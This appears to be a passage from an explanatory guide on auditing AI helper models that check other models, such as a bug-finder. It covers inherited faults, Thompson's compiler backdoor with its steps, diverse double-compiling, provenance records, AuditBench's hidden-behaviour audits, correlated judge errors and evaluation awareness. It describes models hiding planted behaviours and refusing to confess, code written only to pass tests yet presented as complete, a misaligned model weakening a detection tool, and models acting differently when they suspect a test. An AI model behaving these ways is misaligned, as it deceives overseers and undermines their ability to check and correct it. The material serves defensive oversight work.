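A judge that learns from its own most consistent verdicts could likewise strengthen a bias it applies every time, such as the preference for confident answers in the medical example. However, Africa and Mani studied one pass of consistency training on models with artificial faults. They didn't test a series of judges, or models that deliberately hide their aims. They also left out subliminal learning because they couldn't produce it reliably across models and data sets, so it may be less of a risk in practice than the most striking experiments suggest.

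### Measuring drift

An overseer could try to catch these changes by measuring how far each new model has moved from the original. *SAHOO* combines four kinds of change into a *Goal Drift Index*, with weights of 0.38 for meaning, 0.29 for the overall distribution of outputs, 0.21 for structure and 0.12 for vocabulary. The researchers set these weights using people's judgments of drift in a small trial, which also produced an alarm threshold of 0.44.

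They then ran Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of improvement on each of 189 tasks. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 for code, mathematics and truthfulness, well below the threshold. But a low average index didn't mean that the answers were honest, since a separate check found 170 rule violations in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled into a stable state, 27.5% and 91.5%, so its claims about stability are hard to assess.

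A general index of this kind could easily miss a narrow change in a helper. If a new bug-finder overlooks one rare type of security hole but otherwise writes the same reports as before, their meaning, structure and vocabulary barely change.

More specific measurements can help when the overseer knows where to look. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, comparing the old and new models' probabilities for the first few words of each answer would have revealed a growing difference, but someone would still have had to read the answers to learn that the difference was harmful.

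Finding the same fault in two generations of models doesn't prove that one passed it to the other, because both may have learned it from a common source. Gong and colleagues argue that showing how the fault spread requires a record of each model's origins and independent tests of its descendants.

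## Records and tests a helper model needs

Programmers dealt with inherited faults long before anyone trained one AI model to check another. A *compiler* translates the source code people write into an *executable*, the file a computer runs. An earlier version of a compiler often translates the next version, so a fault can pass between them. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how to hide such a fault in the compiler's executable, where nobody could find it by reading the source code.

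### Thompson's compiler

Thompson began with a harmless example. Programmers write the C compiler in C itself. Suppose they want it to accept a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab character. The old compiler rejects \v, so at first the new source code has to give the character's number, 11. Once the old compiler has translated that version, the programmers can replace the 11 with \v. The new executable already contains the number and inserts it into every later version, although the number no longer appears in the source code.

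A hidden flaw can spread in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code that recognises when the compiler is translating the program that checks users' passwords. It makes that program accept one secret password for every account.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises when the compiler is translating itself. It inserts both pieces into the new compiler.
3. The attacker translates this altered source code once and installs the result as the official compiler.
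4. The attacker removes both pieces from the source code.

Anyone who rebuilds the compiler from the clean source code still gets the flaw. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking the source code protects people from a program they can't trust.

A helper model's training data is a little like the source code in Thompson's compiler attack, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait that no reviewer would find in the examples. But a bug-finder can pass on a blind spot that nobody put there, whereas an attacker has to plant Thompson's flaw.

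### Rebuilding with an independent compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect the attack. It requires a second compiler, T, that doesn't contain the same hidden flaw. In the simplest case, compiler A supposedly comes from its own source code, translated by an identical copy of A. The check then has three steps:

1. T translates A's source code. The result, A₁, contains different machine instructions from A, because T translates in its own way. It should still behave as the source code specifies.
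2. A₁ translates A's source code again, producing A₂.
3. Trusted software compares A₂ with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden flaw, A and A₂ are identical, because two programs with the same behaviour have translated the same source code. If A contains Thompson's flaw, the files differ because A₂ lacks it.

Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers. They included GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler with a deliberate flaw, which the method detected. A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read the source code to judge whether it is any good.

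Wheeler also recommends first repeating the original build in the original way. In his experience this often fails, because many organisations don't record everything the build depends on. The repeat acts as a control, since a later mismatch could otherwise come from a missing setting. It can't replace the main check, because a compiler with Thompson's flaw passes it by inserting the flaw again.

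### Why the remedy carries over only in part

In the running example, the first bug-finder corresponds to the old compiler because it produced the labels that trained the second bug-finder. The company could have human experts or another developer's bug-finder label the same programs. It could then train a new model on those labels, from unrelated starting weights, and compare it with the second bug-finder.

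A bit-for-bit comparison would be useless here, because two training runs with the same data rarely produce identical weights. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training splits large sums across many processors, and the order of additions can vary between runs. Each small difference changes the weights slightly, which changes the next step of training. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this tends to slow training and may not work on different hardware.

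Perfectly reproducible training wouldn't solve the problem either. A programming language's definition determines what a correct compiler has to do, but no definition determines whether a confusing variable name counts as a bug, so two competent bug-finders can disagree. The company therefore has to compare the models' behaviour and know how much disagreement to expect.

For example, suppose the company retrains the second bug-finder three times on the original data and runs the copies on 3,000 programs. Any two copies disagree on about 3% of the programs, while the model trained on independent labels disagrees with the second bug-finder on 8%, or 240 programs. People can read those 240 to see whether the disagreements are scattered or concentrated in one kind of code, such as code that handles passwords.

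This comparison has two weaknesses that Wheeler's method doesn't have. It covers only the programs that the company tries. If 3,000 randomly chosen programs reveal no harmful difference, such differences could still affect 1 program in 1,000, because

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 5%,

so a test of this size would miss a difference that common one time in twenty. A flaw with a specific trigger, like the women's names that made one student answer in French, is even harder to find.

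The other weakness is that the independent labeller may miss the same bugs as the first bug-finder. Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, whereas two unrelated teams of compiler writers are unlikely to have hidden the same password in their work.

### What the record should hold

Wheeler's trouble with incomplete records is a good reason to write everything down during training. For the second bug-finder, the record would include at least:

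- *Starting weights:* the exact file, since a model's name may cover several versions.
- *Data sources:* where each program came from, and which examples the company threw away and why.
- *Author of each label:* a person or a model, with the model's version, and whether the person saw the model's verdict first.
- *Code and settings:* the training code, software versions and random seeds, as well as the instructions for any model that wrote data.
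- *Approver:* who accepted the bug-finder, what test results they saw, and which models helped to produce those results.

A record of who wrote each label matters most when somebody discovers a fault in one of the labellers. Suppose the second bug-finder trained on 10,000 labelled programs. The first bug-finder labelled 7,000 of them alone, a reviewer confirmed its reports on another 2,000, and experts labelled the last 1,000 without help. The company now learns that the first bug-finder always missed one kind of security hole. It can keep the experts' 1,000 labels and recheck the other 9,000. The 2,000 reviewed labels need rechecking too, because confirming a reported bug doesn't reveal an unreported one. If the record lists only "AI and people" as the source, all 10,000 labels are suspect, along with the labels that the second bug-finder has since written to train a third.

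The record should also cover how the company built its tests, because the approver needs to know whether the first bug-finder helped write the test for its successor. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluate those same models, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage them. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a misaligned model had weakened a detection tool they asked it to build.

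### What signatures and lineage tests can prove

A company can protect an approved model with a digital signature. Software computes a *hash* of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The company signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company can also sign the training data and the record itself, so that nobody can replace them unnoticed.

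A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since somebody with the key signed it. This is useful if an attacker or a careless employee swaps the approved bug-finder for another version. But a company can also sign a false record, and signing a model doesn't remove its flaws. The official compiler in Thompson's attack could have had a valid signature.

In *lineage testing*, a tester looks for evidence that one model descends from another. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so the fine-tuned model's weights stay much closer to those of its starting model than to those of an unrelated one. When the weights aren't available, the tester can compare the two models' answers to many prompts, although this evidence is weaker.

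Such a test can expose a false record. If a supplier sells the company an "independent" bug-finder whose weights nearly match those of the company's own, the two are probably related. The match doesn't show which came first, since both may descend from the same open-weight model, or who labelled the training data. A second bug-finder could also be trained entirely on the first one's reports and inherit its mistakes, yet have unrelated weights because it started from a different model. A comparison of weights would miss this connection, so as of 2026 the company still depends on an honest record of where the labels came from to trace it.

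### How well can an audit find hidden behaviour?

Records can suggest where a fault came from, but only after someone has found the fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI investigator finds behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model.

Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. A third handles impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases, then presents it as a complete solution.

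The researchers planted each of fourteen behaviours in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on fictional documents about a model with that behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or by also penalising confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI model decided whether any guess was right. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and repeated every investigation 16 times. The table shows some of the results.

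| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues a text outside the chat format, and a second AI model writes many openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message, and a second AI model writes many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model continues a reply that somebody else has begun, and a second AI model writes many beginnings | 51.6% |
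| Any of these three without the second AI model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the investigator worse, even when their output contained useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Two of the three reasons they give are that the investigator often ignored good tools and that tools could distract it. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. With the Petri results, the number of runs out of 64 in which it noticed the model that deferred to users rose from 17 to 41. For the model that withheld information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37, because the investigator relied on the Petri results and explored less.

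The third reason was that the investigator misinterpreted the evidence. For the model that wrote code to fit the test cases, one tool found activations related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

Because reviewers will use the bug-finder as a tool, the company should test it alone and then test reviewers with and without it, on code with known faults. Reviewers may do better or worse with the bug-finder than its solo results suggest. McAleese and colleagues' contractors reported fewer false bugs than the critic they worked with, while Bridgers described raters who became worse at catching an assistant's mistakes.

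*AuditBench* also gives some idea of how much to trust an audit that finds nothing. Averaged over the sets of tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the hidden behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new bug-finder has a hidden behaviour, and that the company can reliably tell a correct guess from a wrong one. If the audit finds 58% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to

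(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%.

If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to 8%. The company can't know which figure applies to its own model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. But Haiku is a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of its tools.

### Planted flaws

The company can measure its bug-finder more directly by planting bugs in working code, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT, and counting how many it misses. The company should also include some unaltered code to measure false alarms.

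The way the company plants bugs can matter as much as the number it plants. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate differed by 29 percentage points between the easiest and hardest groups of models, although both had the same 14 behaviours. That is more than the 22.5 points gained overall by adding the best tool. Testing with bugs planted in only one way could therefore make a bug-finder look much better than it is. The company could combine bugs that people insert by hand, real bugs from old projects, and changes made by an unrelated model. The first bug-finder is a poor choice for planting bugs because it will probably leave out the kinds it doesn't recognise.

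Rare but serious bugs need a test of their own. A bug-finder that catches all 30 planted password faults could still miss almost 10% of such faults, because a 10% miss rate would produce a perfect score about 4% of the time. Catching 300 out of 300 would lower the highest plausible miss rate to about 1%. A general test with 1,000 bugs, three of which involve passwords, would provide almost no evidence about this risk.

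### Fresh expert labels

Planted bugs include only the kinds that somebody thought of. To find other kinds, experts need to examine a random sample of ordinary code, including code in which the bug-finder found no bugs. They should do this before seeing its results. Their labels also need to be new, because the company may already have used the old ones to train the bug-finder or to choose between versions of it.

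Experts are expensive, and the company could use an AI judge to reduce the number of expert labels it needs, with the remaining labels correcting for the judge's bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can cut the number of expert labels by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. If a reliable estimate would take 1,000 expert labels without the judge, it takes at least 500 with it. This limit usually applies when an overseer evaluates a subject model stronger than itself.

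This limit applies to measuring a model's accuracy. Reddy M and Karmakar made a much larger saving by labelling the outputs that a verifier scored highest and using those labels to improve the verifier. Those outputs aren't a random sample, so they are a poor basis for estimating overall accuracy. The company needs some labels from a random sample and some from the highest-scored outputs, and should keep the two sets separate.

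### Training a model to exploit the helper

A bug-finder may do well on ordinary code and still be easy to fool. Subject models that train on its scores will tend to find its weaknesses, as the Atari agents did with a frozen reward model. The company can look for these weaknesses first by training a separate model to exploit the bug-finder. This model gets a higher reward when the bug-finder approves code that a more reliable check, such as running the code, shows to be faulty.

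For example, suppose the bug-finder approves 90% of an ordinary model's programs, and 88% of those work. After the adversarial training, it still approves 90%, but only 60% of those work. The company has then found a weakness in the bug-finder and has examples to study. It should keep the adversarial model isolated and never use it for real work.

The test is less informative when the adversarial model fails. The adversarial model may be too weak or may not have trained for long enough, so a later subject model could succeed where it failed. The test also depends on having a check more reliable than the helper under test. The company can check code by running it, but it may have no such check for an AI-written assessment of another model's safety.

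### How many opinions do several judges give?

One bug-finder can be wrong, so an obvious precaution is to use several from different developers. Kohli measured how much this helps with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer.

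If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At this correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other data sets, the panel did worse than its best member. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

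Unanimous verdicts deserve particular attention because an overseer is most likely to accept them without further checks. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them.

In this test, a judge is "wrong" when it disagrees with most of the people, so some of the shared errors may reflect a different understanding of the task. For instance, when all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction where people didn't. Kohli accounted for the fact that people disagree more on some items than others, but this explained only a small part of the main result.

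Larger panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one data set, 8 in another and 4 in a third. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number in each data set would have been far below one. The paper warns that difficult items can also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the models share a specific fault.

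Switching to a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. One possible explanation is that the judges had similar training. Another is that the scoring followed conventions that nobody had written down for them. The data don't show which is right.

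Models also tend to give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how closely the mistakes of nine judges matched those of 39 other models, then had the judges mark the other models' answers without an answer key. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since the more accurate models also resembled the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

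In one example, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as correct on 71% of questions and a large Llama model on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked the weaker model higher. A company whose bug-finder and coding model share a base model should therefore expect the bug-finder to approve somewhat too much of the coding model's code. The company can measure this by comparing how often the bug-finder approves code from different models with how often that code works.

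Some errors can be detected without correct labels. If a bug-finder outputs both that a function always returns a positive number and that it sometimes returns zero, at least one of these statements must be false. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that shared errors can be internally consistent. If several models make the same error about a function and their other conclusions follow logically from it, their outputs will contain no contradictions, either within one model or between models.

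### When the model suspects a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in the test as in use, and that assumption is becoming less safe. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One finding concerned a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

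A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally. Anthropic tried to distinguish suspicion from changed behaviour by examining models' internal activity during its audits. An AI judge classified 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 32% of Opus 5's as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post that cites these numbers, argues that Anthropic says little about how the models' behaviour changed, or by how much. A change such as choosing a shorter answer hardly matters, but if a model became more careful, the audits make it look safer than it is.

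Both figures describe a powerful general model. A small bug-finder may not detect that it is being tested, but helpers are increasingly built from models that can. The bug-finder could also learn a cruder habit during training, such as checking short, tidy programs more closely because those usually contained planted bugs.

The company can check for this by hiding some of its planted bugs in everyday work and removing them before release. Suppose the bug-finder catches 95 of 100 bugs in the official test and 80 of 100 similar bugs in everyday work. That difference is too large to be chance. The bug-finder might be reacting to the test, or everyday code might be harder to read. To find out which, the company could give the bug-finder the same program in both settings.

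### A worked example: approving the bug-finder

The table below applies these records and tests to the second bug-finder. It combines evidence from this and earlier sections, and no standards body has adopted it. The company would have to set its own numerical limits before testing, based on how much harm a missed bug could do.

| Risk | What to record | Test | Result that should block its use |
|---|---|---|---|
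| It learned the first bug-finder's blind spot | Who or what wrote each label, and whether a person checked the whole program | Experts examine a random sample of code that both bug-finders passed | The experts find a serious kind of bug that both repeatedly miss |
| It inherited a trait through harmless-looking data | Starting weights, and every model that wrote training data | Train a comparison model with independent labels and unrelated starting weights, then compare their behaviour | The two disagree far more than repeat training runs do, and the second bug-finder is usually wrong on one type of code |
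| It misses rare, serious bugs | Who planted the test bugs, and how | Plant a separate set of bugs for each serious kind | It misses more of any one kind than the company's limit allows, even if its average is good |
| It finds bugs but doesn't help the reviewer | How the reviewer sees its reports | Reviewers check code with known bugs, with and without its help | Reviewers with help miss more serious bugs |
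| A coding model can learn to fool it | Which models have trained on its scores | Train an isolated model to exploit it, and run the resulting code | It keeps approving code while the share that works falls sharply |
| It makes the same mistakes as the other checkers | The developer, base model and training data of every checker | Count the known bugs that all the checkers miss | The checkers together miss more than the limit allows, and no different kind of check covers those bugs |
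| It behaves differently in tests | Who built the tests, and which models helped | Put the same bugs in an official test and in everyday work | It catches clearly fewer in everyday work |
| It is out of date | Which coding models produced its training data | Repeat the main tests on code from each new coding model | Its results fall below the level at which the company approved it |
| Somebody has replaced or altered it | The approver, and the signed hash of the approved file | Check the signature every time the model starts | The signature is missing or doesn't match |
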